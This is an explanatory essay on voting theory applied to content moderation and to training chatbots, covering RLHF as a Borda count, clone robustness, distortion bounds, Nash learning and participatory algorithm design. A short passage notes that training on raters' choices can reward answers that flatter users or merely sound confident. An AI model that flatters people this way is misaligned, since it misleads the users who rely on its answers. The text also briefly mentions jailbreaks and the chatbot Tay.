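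Systematicity resembles Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and one way to avoid the contradictions resembles Black's single-peaked preferences. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that the contradictions disappear if people can be lined up so that, on every claim, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. Dana, Eli and Fay can't be lined up this way. Each of them is alone on one of the three questions, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

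A site that can't count on such agreement can give up systematicity instead. Its moderators can vote on the reasons and let those votes determine the result, which removes the post, or they can vote only on the result, which keeps it. The better choice depends partly on which errors the site most wants to avoid. Suppose three moderators each have a 70 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, and all their errors are independent. The table shows how likely the site is to remove the post.

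| What is true of the post | Vote on the reasons | Vote on the result |
|---|---|---|
| False and harmful | 61% | 49% |
| False but harmless | 17% | 11% |
| True and harmless | 5% | 2% |

Voting on the reasons catches more posts that break the rule but also removes more that don't. With many moderators, voting on the reasons is almost always right. Voting on the result would lead a large panel to keep most of the posts it should remove, because each moderator has only a 49 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of recognising that a post is both false and harmful.

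This argument assumes that harm is a matter of fact. If the moderators disagree about values instead, removing a post that two of the three want to keep is harder to defend.

Voting on the reasons gives the site an explanation it can publish and apply to similar posts. After a vote on the result alone, the site can't tell whether the post survived because it was true or because it was harmless. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that a missing explanation may be acceptable in law but not in general. It also points out that voting on the reasons works only if the questions divide neatly into reasons and conclusions, which they often don't under vague rules about "toxic" content.

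Voting on the reasons also gives moderators an incentive to lie. Eli thinks the post is false but wants to keep it, and can do so by answering that it is true. A yes-or-no vote on the result gives Eli no incentive to lie.

Some sites may avoid the contradiction only because they never ask both questions. In Chen and Lee's data, women and Asian respondents wanted comments removed more often than men and White respondents did, even though they didn't rate the comments as more toxic. A classifier trained only on toxicity ratings would miss this difference, because people can agree about how toxic a comment is and still disagree about what the site should do.

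### When should one person decide?

Some choices shouldn't be put to a vote. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) gives the example of the colour of your own walls, which should be up to you even if a majority would prefer them white. Sen required only that at least two people each have one pair of options between which their own preference decides for the group. He proved that no rule can guarantee even this if it also accepts every combination of preferences, ranks one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, and never produces a cycle.

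Sen's best-known example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people, one prudish and one lewd.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd person reads it |
| Lewd person | The prude reads it | The lewd person reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book than let it corrupt the lewd person, and the lewd person would also rather the prude read it, to enjoy the prude's discomfort. If the choice is between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, the prude should decide, and would choose nobody. If the choice is between the lewd person reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd person should decide, and would choose to read it. Together, these choices rank the lewd person reading it above the prude reading it. But both people prefer the opposite,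 so the three options form a cycle.

The paradox arises because both people care about what the other reads. A site could avoid it by ignoring such preferences and letting people choose only what they see themselves. That seems right when someone disapproves of another person's taste in jokes, but not when a post gives out someone's home address. The victim has a good reason to care about what strangers see, and hiding the post from the victim alone would not make them safer.

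A reasonable test is whether a post harms mainly the people who choose to see it or others as well. Swearing and gory pictures mostly affect the viewer, so each user can set their own limit. Threats, private addresses and calls to attack someone can hurt people who never see them, so the site needs one rule for everyone. Insults about a group fall in between, because a member of the group can hide them but neighbours and employers may still read and believe them.

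### Personal settings and their limits

*Take the Power Back* (2026) cites a representative survey of 984 American adults, who preferred personal moderation tools to platform decisions for content that breaks social norms. Personal settings also accommodate disagreement better than any jury can, because users don't have to share a filter.

Existing moderation tools often disappoint users. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025), one participant complained that Reddit's "Not Safe For Work" label could refer to anything, and another said that asking TikTok for less of something tended to bring more of it. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) found that adding more levels to a filter doesn't necessarily give people more control. Its participants were enthusiastic about using examples to teach a filter what to hide. The study recommends giving users feedback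 on how well their settings work and letting them vary those settings by context, such as hiding a word in their news feed but not in direct messages.

Examples also fit the finding that models learn far more from a person's own ratings than from demographic details. The software behind jury learning could in principle serve as a personal filter with a jury of one. But a new user would have to rate some unpleasant comments before it worked well, and the people who receive the most abuse would probably have the most work to do.

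Hiding abuse may not discourage it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, in which filtering made offensive content less visible but did not change how users behaved. A personal filter can also hide threats that the target needs to know about, or evidence they could take to the police. It does little against scams, because the people most likely to fall for them may not know what to filter.

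## What voting rule is hidden in training a language model on people's comparisons?

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce the kind of answer people chose. All the leading AI labs use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Under ideal conditions, the training code ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule, even though nothing in the code looks like an election.

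### From comparisons to rewards

A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. A program called the reward model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, or reward. The company then adjusts the language model to produce high-reward answers more often.

The usual way to fit the rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers answer y to answer z with probability

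P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

where r(y) and r(z) are the two rewards. Equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. The software looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Since each answer has just one reward, the model treats disagreement between raters as random error around an opinion they all share.

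In the last step, a penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. If training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(s × r(y)), where s is larger when the penalty is weaker.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that when raters really disagree, the rewards fitted by this procedure put the answers in the same order as their Borda counts. This result assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that every pair of answers is equally common, and that the software can give each answer any reward.

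1. Raising r(y) slightly improves the fit to the comparisons between y and z if y beats z more often than the formula predicts, and worsens it if y wins less often. The size of the effect is proportional to the gap between the actual and predicted win rates.
2. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) helps, so these gaps must cancel out across all of y's opponents. The average win rate that the formula predicts for y therefore equals its actual average win rate.
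3. Count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, so that every answer faces the same opponents. The predicted average win rate then depends only on an answer's own reward, and a higher reward always means a higher win rate. So the order of the rewards is the order of the actual win rates.

An answer's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale, because the Borda count gives an answer one point for every rival it beats on each voter's ballot. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had derived the equation in step 2 by 1929, in work on tournaments.

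If the three posts in the pinned-post example were answers to a prompt and the hundred users were the raters, the result would be as follows.

| Answer | Borda count | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 104 | 52% | 0.05 |
| B | 109 | 54.5% | 0.12 |
| C | 87 | 43.5% | −0.17 |

B gets the highest reward, and the fitted formula predicts that about 52 per cent of users would choose it over A, although 53 of the hundred users prefer A. The gaps in reward are small, but the last stage of training can magnify their effect. If the language model originally gave each answer a third of the time and s is 20, then after that stage it will give B 79 per cent of the time, A 21 per cent and C almost never.

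RLHF therefore shares the strengths and weaknesses of Borda's rule. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics of the rule say this rewards blandness. RLHF also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and raters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Many companies collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research. Fitting rewards to those majority labels instead ranks answers by Copeland's rule, because an answer's win rate becomes the share of its rivals that it beats. A then comes first because it beats both of its rivals.

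However, that result holds only when the majority is taken over the whole population. If a company took the majority of three randomly chosen raters each time, A's average win rate would be 53 per cent and B's 57, so B would still come first. This is because a majority of three raters reverses a 53 to 47 split in the population nearly half the time.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the raters also see two paraphrases of B, and split evenly whenever they compare two versions of it. A is now compared with three versions of B and with C, for an average win rate of 52.5 per cent. B is compared with A, C and its own two paraphrases, for an average of 52.25 per cent. A overtakes B, although no rater has changed their mind and the paraphrases add no new ideas.

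Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a property that would prevent this. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one barely changes the other rewards and gives the two near-copies almost the same reward. More precisely, for any tolerance δ, however small, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no reward by more than δ. They prove that the standard method lacks this property.

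To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by how distinctive it is. They treat all possible answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together, and an answer's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. A comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. If the three versions of B share the weight that B had alone, B ranks first again. They prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if people have similar opinions of similar answers.

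The researchers tested both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, answers about romance had the highest average reward at first, but answers about art did once the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted method, the rewards barely changed. The test shows that the problem can occur, but with one prompt and simulated raters it can't show how common it is. The weights also depend on how the software measures similarity. A distance based on vocabulary might treat "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" as near-duplicates.

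### Reward models that overrule everybody

The Borda result assumes that each answer's reward can be set independently. A real reward model must score answers it has never seen, so it calculates rewards from an answer's features, and changing the reward of one answer changes others too. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

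They study linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. A simplified version of their construction has two features, length and warmth, measured relative to a short, neutral answer.

| Answer | Length | Warmth | Ranking by 60 users | Ranking by 40 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | First | Third |
| Y | 1 | 1 | Second | Second |
| Z | 0 | 0 | Third | First |

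The 60 users give an answer one point per unit of length and three per unit of warmth. The other 40 subtract one point per unit of length and don't care about warmth. The best linear fit to both groups' choices is a reward of about 0.27 per unit of length and nothing for warmth.

Now someone edits Z to make it slightly shorter and warmer, with the gain in warmth half the size of the cut in length. The 60 like the edit because the added warmth outweighs the lost length, and the 40 like it because the answer is shorter. But the reward model lowers the answer's reward because it has learned only that longer is better. If the edit is small enough, adding the edited answer to the training data doesn't help, because ranking this one pair correctly would barely improve the overall fit, while the necessary change in the weights would worsen the fit to the other comparisons.

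Ge and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond Bradley–Terry to essentially every convex loss function. A loss function measures how badly a model fits its data, and convex ones are the easiest to minimise. With linear rewards, training on any of these losses can produce a ranking that violates unanimous preferences. It can also fail to return the majority's ranking, even when the majorities on all pairs are consistent and a linear model could reproduce them. Fitting the model to majority labels fixes the second failure but not the first. Ge and colleagues therefore designed a version of Copeland's rule that considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference, and it avoids both failures.

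How much this matters in practice is unclear. Companies often train the features along with the weights, which makes the model more flexible, although Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the failure to richer models. Raters are also rarely unanimous. The theorem's main lesson is that a program that only approximates a voting rule may lack one of the rule's good properties.

### Comparisons hide how strongly people feel

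Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, that information may determine whether they can afford college. A comparison records only which answer a student chose, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

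Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can cost. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and call this value its utility. Each user chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap in utility is multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they like better. The distortion of a training method is then

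(best possible average utility) / (average utility under the method)

in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the benefit that a fully informed designer could have given them.

Some loss of average utility is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible answers. The grant answer is worth 1 to a minority of one fifth of users and 0 to the majority. Every other answer is worth 0 to the minority and 0.1 to the majority. The minority nearly always chooses the grant answer, and the majority chooses against it about 62 per cent of the time, so the grant answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. The grant answer has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but with one comparison per user, the data don't show which answer is better.

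By making such examples as bad as possible, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method that sees only one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

They also prove that Borda's rule, and so RLHF without the penalty for straying, never does worse than the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
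|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make things worse because mistakes carry information about how strongly people feel. People who barely prefer one answer to the other choose almost at random, while people with strong preferences choose consistently, so win rates partly reflect strength of preference. As β grows, even people with weak preferences choose consistently, and this information disappears.

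Gölz and colleagues point out that the bounds also apply to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' comparisons. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

### Is RLHF much worse with the penalty?

Gölz and colleagues found that the penalty for straying can make the loss grow exponentially with β. Their proof uses three answers, a, b and c. For example, suppose β is 10 and almost everybody values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while 2 users in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. If raters see c 30,000 times as often as a or b, the rewards of a and b depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Both nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of the few users who prefer it, so it gets a higher reward than a.

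That would be harmless if the model could switch to c, which has the highest reward of all. But if the model almost never produced c originally, and the penalty keeps it that way, training moves it from a to b, which is worth about a five-hundredth as much to the average user.

The example depends on raters spending nearly all their time on an answer that the model hardly ever gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, proves that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When raters compare answers drawn from the model's original distribution, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible. With a mismatch, the loss in a typical case grows in proportion to β times the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. A company can therefore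 avoid the worst outcomes by having raters compare answers its model gives, though it still faces the smaller loss that no method can avoid with this kind of data.

Collecting more information from each rater would reduce that loss. If a population splits evenly between two answers, one comparison per person can't show whether everyone is indifferent or half the people strongly favour each. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of opinions, under certain assumptions. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

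### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. Because the preference model doesn't have to place all answers on one scale, it can represent a cycle of majorities.

The language model then trains by playing a game against other versions of itself. Each version produces an answer, and the one whose answer people would probably prefer wins the round. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy (a set of probabilities for giving each answer) that no other policy beats more than half the time.

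*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this goal matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which theorists have studied since the 1960s. A maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it by a positive margin on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1, so the hundred users would always get A. In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, each answer gets a probability of one third. When the majorities in a three-way cycle differ in size, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

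| Majority | Margin | Answer left out | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 55 to 45 | 10 | C | 1/6 |
| B beats C, 60 to 40 | 20 | A | 1/3 |
| C beats A, 65 to 35 | 30 | B | 1/2 |

Nash learning also achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, and the proof is short. Let ℓ be (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, where σ(β) is the chance that a user chooses an answer worth 1 over one worth 0. For any two answers worth u and v to a user, the chance of choosing the first is at most

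1/2 + β(u/4 − ℓv)

Averaging over users and answers turns u and v into the average utilities of two policies. Let the first be the Nash policy, with average utility N, and the second be the best possible policy, with average utility M. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any rival, so N/4 − ℓM can't be negative. M/N is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound above. The argument still holds with a limit on straying, if M is the best average utility within that limit.

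Maximal lotteries have weaknesses of their own. If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, the other 49 per cent never get theirs. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the other answers' probabilities, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are. For example, if A is the Condorcet winner and 51 per cent of people prefer a paraphrase of it, all of A's probability moves to the paraphrase.

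The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, when summarising texts, a preference model agreed with human ratings about 78 per cent of the time at its peak, compared with 76 per cent for a reward model of the same size. This is a small gain in predicting ratings, and it doesn't show whether people liked the resulting summaries. In controlled experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that their method followed majorities, and handled cycles and irrelevant alternatives, more reliably than standard RLHF. These experiments tested situations where the theory predicts that the two methods will differ, so they don't show how often the difference would matter to a chatbot's users.

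### Changing the loss function

A designer can also keep rewards and change how the software fits them. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules. The clone-robust weights and the majority labels each change the loss, and therefore the rule. Another option is to ask raters for scores instead of comparisons and fit the rewards by least squares. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each reward then approaches the average of the raters' scores. This average reflects how strongly raters feel, but only if a seven means the same thing from every rater.

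Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data, such as a rater's income, is affecting the choices. They tested the method on comparisons Anthropic had collected from raters told to choose either the more helpful answer or the one that better avoided assisting with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without data on which instruction each rater had followed. When the researchers judged answers by the low end of the range, the reward model much less often favoured answers to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

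### Several policies instead of one

If users want different things, a company could train more than one reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models, so that the share of them favouring an answer matches the share of raters who favour it. The chatbot could then show several answers, let the user choose a perspective, or pick a reward model at random each time. Picking at random resembles the random-ballot lottery, and it suits requests for poems better than requests for medical advice.

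A chatbot can serve users with different preferences better if it has information about them. Suppose half the users want one answer and half want another, and each user gets a utility of 1 from the answer they want and 0 from the other. Any single policy that ignores who the user is gives an average utility of 1/2, but a chatbot with enough information to identify each user's group can reach 1. Real groups overlap, however. A user may be young, a parent and an expert, and training a separate policy for every combination would leave too little data for each.

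Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, solve this by keeping one set of probabilities per group and giving each user a weighted mixture of their groups' probabilities. They prove that the method matches the best possible distortion bound within every group at once. The number of users it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more data.

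They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The software received one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure how well each group did. A second test used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which a language model rated while playing 16 different characters. The table gives the distortion for the group that fared worst. A distortion of 1 means the group did as well as it would under the single policy that was best for it.

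| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate probabilities for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the worst-off group of coffee drinkers, serving a coffee at random was better than Nash learning. Training on everybody's comparisons had raised the average for the population but lowered it for several groups. Random choice did badly in the second test partly because two of the six answers were false. Neither test involved training a language model. The researchers also chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so the gains could be smaller for groups chosen without looking at that sample.

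Tailoring answers to individuals goes further, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

### Are preferences the right thing to aggregate?

All of these methods try to combine people's preferences well, but in 2025 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that preferences are the wrong target. A choice between two answers doesn't record the reasons behind it, and someone may prefer an answer because it flatters them or sounds confident. The researchers would instead hold an AI system to standards that suit its role, as people do with doctors and teachers, and have everyone affected take part in agreeing on them.

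Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, moves in this direction by replacing some of the human comparisons with a language model's judgments of answers against a written list of principles. Halpern and colleagues reply that the same problem then arises for the principles. People disagree about which ones belong on the list, and somebody has to decide what happens when honesty and kindness conflict. Agreeing on standards for a role still requires a rule for combining views, for the same reason.

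A second reply is that a company can keep the same mathematics but ask raters which answer is more accurate, or which better follows a professional standard, instead of which they like. The votes are then judgements that can be right or wrong, and Bradley–Terry's assumption that raters make random errors about a shared truth becomes more reasonable. The assumption still fails if raters share a misconception, because the reward model would treat more votes as further evidence for it.

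The objection is strongest where a good answer depends on facts or expertise that raters lack. It is weaker for matters such as tone, humour or length, where the quality of an answer depends mostly on what people like.

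## What must designers decide before any votes are counted?

Before a site can apply a voting rule, somebody has to decide whose votes to collect and what counts as a vote. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses this point to criticise the hope that an AI system could avoid its designers' biases by following the views of society as a whole. Society has no single view, because different ways of collecting and combining opinions give different answers. The designers have to decide what Baum calls standing (who counts), measurement (how the system learns what they think) and aggregation (how it combines their views).

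Designers can't leave these decisions to a vote, because that vote would also need voters and a rule. In the United States and other countries, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

### Three decisions and a fourth

Standing is a problem for any feed that learns from engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists users, non-users, content producers and platforms among the people and organisations a recommender affects. If a neighbourhood site promotes a false rumour about a shop, readers vote for the rumour by clicking on it, but a shopkeeper without an account has no vote. Giving a vote to everyone affected is rarely possible. Baum points out that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that somebody would have to vote on behalf of future generations.

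Designers must decide how to measure what users want, because people's behaviour often differs from what they say they want, as it did with political posts on Twitter. Stray and colleagues ask what a recommender should do if it can infer that someone looking for dieting videos has an eating disorder. Showing the videos respects the person's choice but may harm them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much less people value future gains than present ones. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity, partly because the studies used different methods. A designer could try to estimate what people would want after careful thought, but would then have to decide how long people should think and whether to have them do so alone or in a group.

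Baum's example of bad aggregation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. A vocal minority messaged it repeatedly and taught it obscenities that many other people didn't want. In effect, people who talked to Tay more had more votes. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better.

Designers must also decide which options users vote on. In the pinned-post example, this decision alone can make any of the three posts win under plurality.

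| Eligible posts | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A 33, B 29, C 38 | C |
| A and B | A 53, B 47 | A |
| B and C | B 62, C 38 | B |

If the majority preferences among three posts form a cycle, the order of voting determines the winner. A site that holds a vote between two of the posts, and then a vote between the winner and the third, will always pin the third. Platforms make similar decisions whenever they remove posts before ranking the rest. Similarly, Community Notes raters can choose only among the notes that people and AI programs have proposed.

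Baum concludes that following society's views can at most reduce how far designers impose their own. This is a strong objection to designers who use voting to avoid thinking about ethics. It also applies to those who expect a crowd to make better decisions than an individual, since they need a standard for "better" that doesn't come from the crowd. Reducing the designers' influence may still be worthwhile. For example, an engineer who gives each user one vote on the pinned post has made an ethical choice but lets the users choose the post.

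In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum later adds that people could bias such a system by changing society itself, in extreme cases through fertility policy or genocide. Some ways of changing society's values, such as honest persuasion, seem legitimate, so designers would need an ethical view to decide which influences to resist.

### A food charity's algorithm

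In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to let the people affected by an algorithm make some of these decisions. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. When a shop has food that is about to expire, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Choosing the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so this choice can leave out the people who most need the food.

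The researchers recruited 23 participants through the charity's staff and by emailing its contacts, counting a couple who took part together as one. They left out the people who eat the food because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the deliveries worked. Staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests instead.

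Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in up to eight factors, such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since they last received a donation. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who compared the two methods, ten chose the software's model and five chose their own rule.

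Comparing organisations and writing a rule could produce different views from the same person. Lee and colleagues report that one staff member thought mostly about travel time when comparing organisations but favoured income and poverty when writing a rule. She found the rule appealing but chose the model learned from her comparisons because it was closer to what mattered in practice.

All but one participant thought a person's voting power should depend on their role. The researchers averaged the participants' suggestions and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

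| Group | Participants | Votes for the group | Votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

Participants gave the staff the most power because the staff knew the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, ranked donors last or tied for last. However, the researchers, not the participants, chose the averaging that produced these weights. The researchers also chose the Borda count, and three participants said they found it hard to think of an alternative to it.

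For each donation, the software uses each participant's model to rank every eligible organisation, then combines the rankings with a weighted Borda count. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice. The list often omitted every group's first choice, which can easily happen under Borda, and seven participants asked to see those choices too.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

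| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index runs from 0, where every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, where one organisation gets them all. Choosing eligible organisations at random gave an index of 32 but, unlike the algorithm, did not favour poorer areas.

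These results show that the charity could probably have spread its food more evenly without longer drives, but not that voting was responsible. The researchers compared the algorithm only with dispatchers and random choice, and a single formula that favored short trips and high poverty might have done as well. The simulation also included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face.

The experiment is now seven years old and ended before the researchers had used the system for live deliveries. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) later reused its models of 18 stakeholders to test a method for inferring how a decision-maker balances different people's interests. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) goes further than the charity's experiment by letting participants in a budgeting process vote on part of the algorithm. They decide how much of the money should be allocated by individual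 votes and how much by shared values.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using WeBuildAI's Borda vote to combine AI models that different people contribute, but does not implement such a system. There is still no standard way to involve people in these decisions. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that participatory projects varied widely and had no shared principles or accountability.

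### Letting predictions vote

The charity's algorithm followed a much larger experiment by some of the same researchers. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used data from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should save when a fatal crash is unavoidable. The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The system learns a model of each person's preferences, merges these into a single model of society, and uses it to predict how people would vote on a new dilemma.

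Once the models have been merged, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest typical utility in the merged model wins or ties for first under plurality, Borda, Copeland and many other rules. This happens because the merged model treats people's views as random variations on one shared view. If option A has a higher typical utility than B, any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. So if no option has a higher typical utility than A, A must win or tie under every rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises extra support.

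Real disagreement does not always follow this pattern. Among the hundred users, 33 rank the posts A, B, C and only 18 rank them B, A, C, which favours A. But 11 rank them B, C, A and nobody ranks them A, C, B, which favours B. The merged model could not produce these ballots, so the voting rules agree only because merging has removed the disagreement that made their results differ. The charity's algorithm avoids this by keeping each person's model separate until the vote.

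Predicted votes make it possible to consult people on decisions too frequent or too fast for a real vote. A busy dispatcher may handle more than a hundred donations a day, and no committee could meet for each one. But the predictions can be poor. When participants in the food study answered 50 new questions, their learned models matched between 56 and 94 per cent of their answers. The Moral Machine models had much less data, with only 14 comparisons per person.

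Even an accurate prediction of people's choices may not measure what a designer assumes it does. Noothigattu and colleagues criticise a similar system for allocating kidneys, which learned how much weight to give each type of patient from comparisons made by 289 people. If people favour a younger patient over an older one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the younger patient is nine times as valuable.

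A model also can't respond to an argument or account for facts missing from its data. One of the charity's staff knew that people at one organisation loved peaches and made pies with them, but no factor in the algorithm captured this. Keeping a dispatcher in charge deals with such exceptions, but there is no time to consult a person when a self-driving car is about to crash.

Predicted votes can also reproduce prejudice. The Moral Machine comparisons included people's gender and age. Lee and colleagues left out the types and addresses of recipient organisations because these could reveal clients' race, gender or age and lead to biased answers. Noothigattu and colleagues would consult the predicted vote only after applying relevant laws, so the vote's fairness depends on what those laws forbid.

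Lee and colleagues think participants could hardly gain by giving false answers, because each person's model affects many unpredictable deliveries. That seems too optimistic about the recipient organisations. A large food pantry could exaggerate how much size should matter and so rank higher for almost every donation, even though its representative would have only three votes in a hundred.

### Choosing a rule by consistency

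If no rule satisfies every axiom, a designer could let the data help choose one. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose the following method:

1. Make a list of acceptable rules.
2. Split the voters into two groups at random and apply each rule to both groups separately.
3. Count how many pairs of options the two resulting rankings put in opposite orders, with half a point for a pair that is tied in either ranking.
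4. Repeat this with many random splits and choose the rule with the lowest average.

Suppose ten users rank three posts A, B, C, another ten rank them A, C, B, and a third ten rank them B, C, A. Plurality gives A 20 votes, B ten and C none, and if the users are split at random into two halves, both halves will usually produce that order. The veto rule ranks posts by how few users put them last. Each post is last on ten ballots, so if more users in one half put A last than B, more users in the other half put B last than A, and the two results conflict. On average, the halves disagree on about 0.07 pairs of posts out of three under plurality and 2.7 under veto, so a method that picks the rule with the least disagreement chooses plurality.

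Berker and colleagues tried this on several kinds of real data. For 119 proposals to use a telescope, ranking by average score was the most consistent of six methods, with 36 per cent of the maximum possible disagreement. Ranking by each proposal's highest score gave 41 per cent, and ranking by its lowest gave 44 per cent. For rankings of proposals for another telescope, a suggested reform made the results less consistent. It dropped each proposal's best and worst placings before using Borda.

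They also studied 25 elections in American cities that used instant runoff. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave identical rankings in all ten random splits, but it wasn't always the same rule. In some cities, instant runoff was the least consistent rule. In Formula One, by contrast, each new points system introduced between 1991 and 2018 ranked drivers more consistently than the one it replaced.

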